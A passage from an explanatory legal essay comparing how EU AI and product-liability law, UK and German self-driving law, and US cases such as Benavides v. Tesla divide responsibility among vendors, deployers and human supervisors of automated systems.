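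So if vendors and regulators read Article 14 as requiring a combination of limits, records and selective human review, it can accommodate some unattended agents, but not all. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues would take this as evidence that the law is poorly suited to agents. It could equally mean that nobody should sell such an agent for use in hiring yet, which is a reasonable result for a safety law.

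Vendors have little official guidance on which agents meet the human oversight requirements. The European standard on human oversight is among those delayed, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specific on agents by early 2026.

### The employee with 240 rejections

Suppose the high-risk duties were already in force when the agent put 240 drafted rejections in the employee's queue. Her manager gave her two hours to clear it, which left her 30 seconds for each one. She approved them all, including the unfair one.

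The vendor's position depends on what the employee could see and do. If the screen showed a score of 41 out of 100 with no reasons, she could not interpret the output correctly, and the vendor probably breached Article 14. If it showed the CV, the reasons and a button to overrule the agent, the vendor has a good defence.

The retailer is in a weaker position because it chose the two-hour limit, and a regulator could reasonably find that someone with half a minute per applicant does not have the "necessary support". If the retailer had also told her to send anything unusual to a manager who never replied, she would have lacked authority as well.

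The employee has broken no duty under the Act. If she had a whole week and still approved everything without reading it, the retailer could discipline her, but it could not pass its own duties on to her. An authority would still ask whether the retailer had trained her and whether anyone had noticed that she never rejected a draft.

A breach by either company helps the applicant only partly because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act gives her no right to sue for it. She is entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and she can still bring a claim under other laws.

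One of these is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's ranking could also count as an automated decision if the employee always followed it, even though the retailer would argue that a person made the decision.

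The agent's log could be the applicant's best evidence, because it would show 240 approvals in two hours and no corrections. If the retailer blamed the employee, she could use the same log to show how little time the retailer had given her.

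## How does traffic law divide responsibility between driver and self-driving system?

The AI Act places duties on companies, so the employee who approved 240 rejections had none of her own under it. Traffic law, by contrast, has always placed most duties on the person behind the wheel. A country that allows cars to drive themselves has to decide which of those duties that person keeps and who takes on the rest. In Britain the answer depends largely on how an Act of Parliament defines "autonomously".

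### Watching the road and taking over

SAE International, which writes technical standards for vehicles, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. Engineers use this scale to describe driving automation, and it is separate from the ISO/IEC levels for AI systems in general. Most legal disputes concern levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in what the person in the driving seat has to do.

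| SAE level | Who must watch the road? | Who must take over when the system can't cope? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time, even while the system steers and controls the speed | The driver, possibly without warning |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driving seat, when the system asks or the car has obviously failed |
| 4 | The system | The system, which stops the car safely if nobody responds |

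At levels 3 and 4, the system does the driving only in the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways in daylight. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives the rule for level 2 as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

SAE's levels of driving automation do not assign liability. In their January 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales quote SAE's description of the scale as "technical rather than legal". A level records what the designer intended, and SAE accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. A manufacturer can therefore call a feature level 2 and tell customers to pay attention, however well the feature drives. A court can still ask whether the manufacturer should have expected customers to ignore that instruction.

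The Law Commissions also found that people in the field disagreed about what each level covered, and recommended that Parliament write its own test.

### What "autonomously" means in Britain

Under section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

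The Law Commissions had advised against using "autonomous" in legislation, partly because a vehicle has no values or desires, and partly because a car with an empty driving seat may still depend on people in a remote control room. Parliament still used "autonomously", but gave it a narrow meaning. A car can travel autonomously under British law without choosing its own goals, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary would require.

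The monitoring condition separates a self-driving car from a car with good driver assistance. To pass the 2024 Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. A car fails if it is safe only while somebody watches the road. If a vehicle passes, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise particular features for particular places and conditions. The authorisation states whether a feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it.

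While such a feature is on, section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from any offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence. Punishing her would be unfair, because she was told that she need not watch the road. The protection can continue after the car hands back control, for example if a collision follows a second later that no careful driver could have avoided.

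The test in a 2018 British law was whether a vehicle "does not need to be monitored", whereas the test in the 2024 Act is whether anyone is monitoring it. A nervous owner who watches the traffic with her hands near the wheel is monitoring the car with a view to immediate intervention, so on a literal reading of the Act it is not travelling autonomously at that moment. She should not lose her immunity for being careful, though, because the definition of a user-in-charge requires only that an authorised feature is on and that she is in a position to take control but has not done so.

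### What the user keeps

The user-in-charge must stay awake, remain in the driving seat, hold a licence and be sober, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). She may watch something on the car's built-in screen, which switches off when she needs to take over driving, but she may not use her phone. She also keeps the duties unrelated to steering or braking. The Law Commissions list insuring the vehicle, checking that loads are secure, making sure children wear seat belts and reporting accidents.

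Her immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car there. She also loses it if she tampers with the car to make a feature work outside its authorised conditions. She commits a new offence if she turns the feature on when a careful user would find it obvious that the car was in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

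When the car reaches the limits of what it can do, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take control. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving, even if she is still looking at the screen. The 2024 Act requires the government to set rules ensuring that the car gives her enough time, drives safely while she prepares, and deals safely with the situation if she never responds. She stays immune if an offence results from the car breaching the rule on users who don't respond.

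In Britain, responsibility returns to the user at the end of the transition period, but the 2024 Act doesn't say how long that period should be. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 313 metres. But the Department for Transport notes that a newer draft UN regulation leaves the manufacturer to justify its own figure. The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), which proposes the safety standard for self-driving cars, leaves handovers to other rules, so Britain has not yet set the length of the period.

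A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. Her best evidence would be the car's record of when it began and stopped driving itself, which the manufacturer will probably hold. The Law Commissions recommended giving insurers access to this record, and a defendant facing prison needs it at least as much.

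### The companies that take over

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or the developer of its software. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test for as long as the authorisation lasts. It needs a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, and its name goes on a public register. Naming the entity avoids the arguments over who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act, where a retailer may learn only after a dispute that it had become the provider.

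If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. Prosecutors can charge the entity with a crime if it misleads the regulator about safety.

Some features, such as those in a driverless taxi, will need nobody in charge. A licensed operator must then detect and respond to problems during each journey. Its staff do not have to watch the road for every car. According to the Law Commissions, if they did, they would be driving the car remotely and it would not be driving itself. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits an offence, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if it kills someone.

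If an authorised car runs a red light and kills a cyclist, the user-in-charge has committed no driving offence. The company would normally face regulatory penalties, though it could still be charged with corporate manslaughter for a gross failure. The Law Commissions chose this approach because they thought companies would learn more from mistakes if the system concentrated on preventing the next one. The drawback is that the cyclist's family may feel that nobody has answered for the death. Parliament has deliberately created a small responsibility gap in criminal law, whereas Matthias thought learning machines would make such a gap unavoidable.

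Parliament has not left the same gap in compensation. Under the 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims first. The victims can include the person in the driving seat, whom ordinary compulsory insurance would not cover. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, or from the manufacturer under product liability law, in which case the insurer rather than the victims has to prove the car was defective.

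### When the British rules start

Neither the authorisation scheme nor the user's immunity was in force in June 2026, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety standard. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that he planned to submit the standard for approval in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, reports that full implementation is expected in the second half of that year.

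A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses is further along. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* counts it among the first working parts of the 2024 Act. The national government issues the permits for London but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, according to the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The rules for private cars have not changed, so in December 2026 a person who sits behind the wheel on a British road and lets the car steer is still its driver.

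### Germany keeps the driver

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017, seven years before Britain legislated. In December 2021, its regulator approved a Mercedes feature that drives in motorway traffic jams.

German law treats the person who switches on such a feature as the driver even while it is in use. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must stay alert enough to take control without delay when the system signals her to, or when she should recognize from obvious circumstances that it can no longer drive as intended.

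The two countries differ most in the second situation. Suppose a tyre bursts on the motorway and the car carries on without issuing a takeover request. A German driver who was reading her email could be at fault, because anyone would have noticed the bang. A British user-in-charge would be immune until the car had issued a request and the time to respond had run out. Germany's rule is close to SAE's level 3, under which the user is also expected to notice an obvious failure. It may prevent some accidents that the British rule would not. But it relies on a person who has been told she can stop watching, and the experiments on approving AI agents' actions give little reason to think she would reliably notice a failure.

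Under German law, a car's "keeper" is the person who runs it at their own expense, usually the owner. The keeper is strictly liable for deaths, injuries and damage the car causes in operation, with an exception for events such as natural disasters. This rule already applied to ordinary cars, but for automated driving the legislature doubled the maximum payment for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

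A pedestrian hit by a car in Germany can claim compensation without finding out whether a person or a computer was driving. Britain achieves much the same result by making the insurer liable. Germany also passed a law in 2021 for vehicles with no driver, which requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. The British operator is instead an organisation, which makes it harder for a company to put the blame on one employee.

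### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

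Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was expected to watch the road and was legally the driver. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, since he also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The claimants replied that Tesla had let customers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and had advertised it in a way that encouraged them to trust it too much.

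In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for losses, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because punitive damages depend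 on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly and still have caused less than half of the harm. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would be about $128 million.

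A business coalition's brief asks the court not to make manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the summary in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made a similar argument about their missing radios and lost. The *Benavides* appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

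If the verdict stands, it will confirm that a manufacturer can be liable even when a level 2 label makes the person in the seat the driver. The jury decided only about this car, its marketing and this crash, so the verdict doesn't establish that level 2 systems are defective in general.

British law would also have treated McGee as the driver, because nobody had authorised Autopilot as self-driving. But the 2024 Act tries to prevent the misunderstanding the claimants described. Once the relevant sections are in force, it will be an offence to market a feature in a way that could confuse drivers about whether they need to pay attention.

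### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a year before the Key Largo crash, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, an employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

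The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found many problems at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, and it did little to check whether that person was paying attention.

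In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company and its employee the way the Florida jury later did between Tesla and McGee.

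Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" describes this pattern. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the company behind it in the same way, by taking the blame for events the operator could barely control. Her earlier examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the confusing systems around them.

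Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she had a brake pedal and watching the road was her job. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had designed a car that depended on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and she was the only one criminally charged. The idea of a moral crumple zone still applies to an operator who is partly at fault if she also carries blame for other people's decisions.

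### Does the British rule avoid the crumple zone?

The immunity in the 2024 Act would not have helped Vasquez. Uber's car needed someone to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately, so it was not travelling autonomously as the Act defines the word. No authority had approved it as self-driving either. Under British law she would have been an ordinary driver, without immunity. The same is true of anyone who watches the road in a test car in London today, even though the work is tedious and the software is unfinished.

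The rule works much better for the owner of an authorised car. From when she switches the feature on until the transition period ends, prosecutors cannot charge her for the car's bad driving, and the company responsible for the car is already on a register. She is most at risk just after that period, when she may have taken the wheel without yet understanding the traffic around her. She must then drive as a careful and competent driver would "in the circumstances". A fair court would count the sudden handover among those circumstances, but the 2024 Act does not expressly require it to.

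Remote staff in the operators' control rooms could become another crumple zone. The Department for Transport distinguishes remote assistants, who might identify an object that the car can't recognise, from remote drivers, who steer and brake. Assistants should not have safety-critical tasks, and the car's system should keep final responsibility for how it drives. The operator remains responsible to the regulator even if it hires another firm to do the work. The government has not yet decided how many cars one assistant may support or what hours assistants may work. An assistant who has to answer alerts from 50 cars at once will be in a similar position to the employee who had two hours to clear 240 rejections.

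### What carries over to office agents

The British test is whether a system is safe when nobody is watching, and it is also useful for judging the retailer's hiring agent. If the agent is acceptable only when someone reads every rejection, the employee is doing the job of a level 2 driver, and the retailer should give her time to do it. If the vendor claims that nobody needs to read the rejections, the vendor and the retailer should be responsible for the unfair ones. The retailer should not be able to tell customers that a person checks every decision while planning the employee's workload as if she didn't have to.

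The rules on handover would also work well for other AI agents. A car has to give the user time to respond and must remain safe if she doesn't. An office agent could likewise leave a rejection email unsent if nobody approves it. But stopping is not always safe. A payment agent that stops halfway through payroll may leave half the staff unpaid.

Other parts of traffic law depend on features of driving that offices lack. A car has one driving seat, so it is usually clear who was supervising. At the retailer, the IT department connected the agent to the company's systems, a manager set the two-hour limit, and the employee clicked "approve". Driving is also a single task, and judges have decided for generations what a careful and competent driver would have done. No such standard exists for an agent that orders stock in the morning and ranks CVs in the afternoon.

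Drivers have to pass a test, and a public authority will have to approve each self-driving feature before anyone relies on it. By contrast, an employee who supervises an office agent needs no licence, and the vendor of a hiring tool will assess its own product under the AI Act. Motor insurance is compulsory, so a crash victim normally gets paid even when the parties disagree about fault. A rejected job applicant has no such insurer to turn to, and because unfair treatment is harder to notice than a car crash, she may never learn of it.

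The retailer's warehouse robot moves around people much as a car does, but British traffic law would not cover it. The Law Commissions limited their proposals to roads and other public places because they thought health and safety law and occupiers' liability were enough for places such as warehouses. Occupiers' liability requires whoever controls a building to take reasonable care to keep visitors safe. Under that law, the injured visitor would claim against the retailer and would have to show that it had been careless.

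## Who is the manufacturer of an AI product that changes after sale?

If the warehouse is in the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets the injured visitor claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. But an AI agent usually changes after it is sold, as the vendor sends updates, the AI lab replaces the model and the retailer connects new tools. By the day of the accident, several companies may have shaped the agent that sent the wrong instruction.

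### When and where the rules apply

The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It originally covered only products launched "after" that date, and the old law covered only those launched before it, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

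An EU directive does not normally bind private companies until each country writes it into national law, and several countries will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by about August 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

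If a country misses the deadline, the visitor would probably have to sue under its old rules. Its courts would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed, and he might have a claim against the state for losses caused by the delay.

### Software is a product, autonomous or not

The directive's definition of a product covers any movable thing, including software, and does not mention autonomy, inference or learning. The retailer's old reordering program was outside the AI Act, but both it and the office agent are products under the directive. If a vendor avoided the AI Act by arguing that its CV ranker was ordinary statistics, the directive would still cover the ranker. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small software firms.

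How an agent behaves matters when a court decides whether it was defective. An agent is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect or the law requires, and the court must consider any ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. An agent's autonomy can therefore help to show that it was unsafe, but cannot exempt it from the directive.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. A vendor might argue that its agent produced only information, a line of text telling the robot where to go. This argument is weak because the visitor is complaining about the software that produced the text. It would be stronger for a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, since the directive would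 not cover a book containing the same advice.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. If the vendor had built its agent on a model that volunteers gave away, the vendor, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does taking users' personal data, unless the developer uses it only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a lab that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

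### Who made the agent

A manufacturer is a company that develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts. The preamble adds that providers under the AI Act should count as manufacturers, so the vendor is one. The retailer would be one too if its own IT staff had built the agent, or if it had put its brand on the vendor's agent and supplied it to franchise shops.

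A retailer that only buys and uses an agent is not a manufacturer. The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's deployer, and it gives no role to the employee who supervises the agent. Anyone harmed by how a business used a product that was not defective has to rely on national law.

Makers of defective components are liable as well. The lab's model is a component whether the vendor runs a copy of it or accesses it over the internet, because the definition includes connected digital services that a product needs to work. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the visitor can claim his whole loss from either the vendor or the lab.

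The lab has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design. It could argue that every language model sometimes gets a number wrong, and that the vendor should not have let one direct a robot without a check. That argument seems good when the model is general-purpose, because its maker does not know what each customer will connect it to.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can also claim from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If he cannot identify a liable company in the EU, he can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does neither within a month, it becomes liable itself.

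### How long the manufacturer stays in control

A vendor that can still update its software remains in control of it, and so remains liable for defects that arise after the sale.

The court judges a product by the safety people could expect when it left the manufacturer's control. An agent that went on sale in 2027 and still receives its vendor's updates in 2030 has not left that control, so it has to meet the expectations of 2030. It does not become defective merely because a better version exists, but the vendor is liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

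Control also affects a defence in European Union law. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, which includes the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control. Suppose that in 2028 researchers find that a common phrase in suppliers' emails makes agents confuse aisle numbers. If an agent still under its vendor's control injures someone in 2029, the vendor could hardly rely on what was unknown in 2027.

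This defence is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine. It is narrower, because it depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the vendor foresaw. People have long known that language models make mistakes, so a vendor would struggle to call an ordinary mistake undiscoverable. Countries may also exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so and that Germany is keeping it for most products. The visitor could therefore receive compensation for an undiscoverable fault in Finland but not in Germany.

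According to the directive's preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a "substantial modification", and the law then treats the modified system as a new product from the moment of the change. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period. By the same reasoning, an agent sold in 2025 may come under the new rules if its vendor substantially modifies it in 2027, though the directive does not directly address that case. When a system changes a little every week, it will be hard to determine when it became a new product.

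### The warehouse accident with the agent as sold

Suppose the vendor sells the office agent with a connection to warehouse robots as a standard feature. The agent reads "aisle 21" in an order and sends the robot to aisle 12, where it hits the visitor.

The robot's maker may be the easiest defendant to hold liable. People expect a warehouse robot to stop for a person whatever instruction it has received, and a court can presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. But if the visitor had been standing behind a shelf where no sensor could detect him, and the robot had stopped as fast as anyone could expect, he would instead need to show that the agent was defective.

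One wrong instruction doesn't settle whether the agent is defective, because the public does not expect any product to be perfect. The vendor would probably point to its on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes. That defence would largely fail, because under the preamble warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could reasonably find an agent that controls heavy machinery defective if it doesn't compare each instruction with the order before sending it.

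The visitor has not seen the agent's logs or test results. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The vendor may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in a form an outsider can understand. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The vendor can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees the documents. It can also demand evidence from the visitor.

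If the case is still too technical to prove in the ordinary way, the visitor can use the presumption for complicated technology. He does not have to explain how the agent works, or even why its workings make his case hard to prove. If he proves a defect that typically causes this kind of injury, the court also presumes that the defect caused his injury. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

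The duty to disclose is less useful when a third party holds the evidence, because it binds the defendant and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The retailer probably holds the security video and some of the logs, so the visitor's lawyer may want to sue the retailer too, if only to get them.

Even if the vendor proved that the retailer let the visitor walk around without an escort, or that the supervising employee ignored an alert, it would owe the visitor the same compensation. A liability cap in the vendor's contract with the retailer would not reduce the visitor's claim either. Only his own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, can do that. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, but under the directive a manufacturer in its position would owe the injured people the full amount and then have to pursue the driver for his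 share.

### After the retailer adds tools

Now suppose the vendor sold the agent only for ordering stock and answering email, and the retailer's IT department connected it to the robots. The retailer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the vendor's control and then put it into service.

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on the safety rules for that product. Where those rules set no threshold, as is probably true for an office agent that is not high-risk, the directive's own test applies. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. Before the change, the worst the agent could do was send a foolish email or place a bad order. Now it can drive a heavy machine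 into someone, so the retailer's change very likely meets both parts of the test.

The same connection would not change anyone's role under the AI Act unless the agent became high-risk. A retailer could get correct advice that it was still only a deployer under the Act, and not realise that it had become strictly liable for injuries.

The meaning of "outside the manufacturer's control" is less clear. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification. Under the preamble, making a connection technically possible or failing to prohibit it does not by itself count as consent. A vendor therefore does not consent to the robot connection by supplying a general connector, but it probably does if it offers a robot connection in its own app store. However, the definition also gives a manufacturer control whenever it can send updates. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody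 could modify a cloud-based agent outside its vendor's control, so the retailer could never become a manufacturer. A court should reject that reading because it would make the rule on modifications useless for most modern software. It should instead ask who approved the change, and consider the vendor's ability to send updates only when deciding how long the vendor remains responsible for its own work.

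The vendor may still be liable when the retailer counts as a manufacturer. If the agent had always confused aisle numbers, the visitor can argue that it was defective when the vendor sold it. The vendor would reply that confusing two numbers in an email endangers nobody, and that the danger arose when the retailer attached a robot. The retailer has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. It would argue that the fault lay in how the language model reads numbers, which its IT staff never touched.

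Both arguments are plausible, but they conflict, and each company has to prove its own. The vendor's argument seems stronger if the real failing was the lack of any check between the agent and the robot, because the retailer built that connection. The retailer's would be stronger if the vendor had advertised the agent as reliable enough to run machinery. The visitor can sue both companies, collect full damages from either one that is liable, and leave them to argue about their shares.

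### Why the wrong order falls outside

The directive does not compensate the retailer for its 9,900 surplus units. It covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, and the retailer is a company. It would not compensate a shopkeeper who traded in her own name either, because it excludes "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury, property damage or loss of data. Even if the delivery had damaged her shelves, she could not claim for them, because the directive excludes property used only for work.

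Defectiveness is also a difficulty, because under the directive it depends on whether a product is safe, not on how well it works. An agent that orders too much is bad at purchasing, but it does not endanger anyone's health or property.

Financial loss counts when it follows from damage the directive covers. The visitor can recover the wages he loses while his leg heals, and the cost of a laptop the robot crushed if he sometimes used it privately. If the retailer had stacked its surplus stock too high and a box had fallen on a customer, the directive would cover her kind of injury, but the vendor could argue that the stacking, not the software, caused it.

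The exclusion also affects consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's coverage of injuries with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Someone whose payment agent sends her savings to the wrong account would have to rely on her contract, banking law or a negligence claim. Privacy violations and discrimination alone do not support a claim under the directive either, so the rejected applicant cannot use it.

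### Should the manufacturer pay?

The main argument for choosing the manufacturer is that it knows the product best, having designed it and kept the test results. It can also correct a fault for every customer at once and include the cost of accidents in its price. The main objection is that the manufacturer did not decide to use the product near this visitor. The directive also gives vendors a reason to make updates impossible, because their responsibility lasts as long as they can send them. Customers would then be left with software that nobody can repair. However, few vendors of cloud-based agents could do this, and other EU laws require security updates for many products.

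Three proposals would have made someone other than the manufacturer responsible, alone or alongside it. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed to make "operators" liable. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022 used the roles defined in the AI Act. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, places liability mainly on the developer but sometimes on the deployer.

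| | Who would have to pay the visitor | The retailer's surplus stock |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | The manufacturer of a defective product or component, or whoever substantially modified the product | Not covered |
| Parliament's proposal | The operators, who control the risk | Not covered |
| AI Liability Directive | A company at fault, with help for the visitor in proving the link | Left to contract and national law |
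| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or in stated cases the deployer | A recognised harm, but the retailer may be unable to sue |

### Operators who control the risk

The European Parliament adopted its proposal by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The proposal was a request to the Commission and never became law.

A "frontend operator" was anyone who exercised some control over a risk connected with an AI system's operation and benefited from it operating. The retailer would have qualified. A "backend operator" continuously defined the technology's features and provided data and essential support, as a vendor does when it hosts and updates an agent. A backend operator already covered by product liability law as a producer would have fallen under that law instead of the rules for operators.

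Autonomy mattered more in the Parliament's proposal than it does in the directive. The Parliament called a system autonomous if it interpreted input and was not limited to its predetermined instructions, even if its goal and its developer's choices constrained it. An autonomous system was high-risk if it had significant potential to cause harm at random, and an annex was to list all such systems. Their operators would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and would have to carry insurance.

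For any other system, the law would presume that the operator was at fault. If the annex had not listed the office agent, the retailer could have escaped liability to the visitor by proving that it had chosen a suitable agent, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The agent's autonomy would not have been a defence.

The Parliament compared an operator to the owner of a car. An injured person usually meets the operator first, and the operator profits from a risk it chose to expose people to. Unlike the directive, the rule also covers accidents in which the product had no defect but was used badly. A presumption against the retailer would have helped the warehouse visitor.

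The main objection is that "control" is too loose a term to show in advance who is responsible. The Parliament defined it as any action that influences the system's operation, which could describe almost everyone in the value chain. It also conceded that an operator may know little about the algorithms and data it is using. The proposal reduced this problem for victims by making each operator liable for the whole sum. Once the victim had been paid in full, the operators would divide the cost according to their degrees of control. They would still have been unable to estimate their shares before an accident.

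### Borrowing the AI Act's roles

The AI Liability Directive would have left national fault law in place and made it easier to use. It took its definitions of "provider" and "user" (the later "deployer") from the draft AI Act. A court could have ordered either one to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant showed that the company had broken certain duties and that the breach had probably influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the system's behavior.

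The proposal would have helped the rejected applicant more than the visitor, because it covered more than injury and damaged property. If she had a fault-based discrimination claim and the retailer had ignored the vendor's instructions on human oversight, she would not have had to prove exactly how that failure led to her rejection. The proposal would also have let companies use one set of roles for both regulation and compensation.

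It was weak because she would still have had to prove fault, and much of its help depended on AI Act duties that do not yet apply to hiring tools. The borrowed definitions would have had little effect on anyone the AI Act gives no role, such as a private individual running an agent at home.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

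The directive already makes software developers liable for injuries in much the same way as makers of chargers. The AI Act, however comprehensive, gives an injured person no right to compensation. The disagreement is about losses the directive excludes and harm that happens before release. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, whereas under the directive a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not marketed the product or put it into service.

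### The American bill

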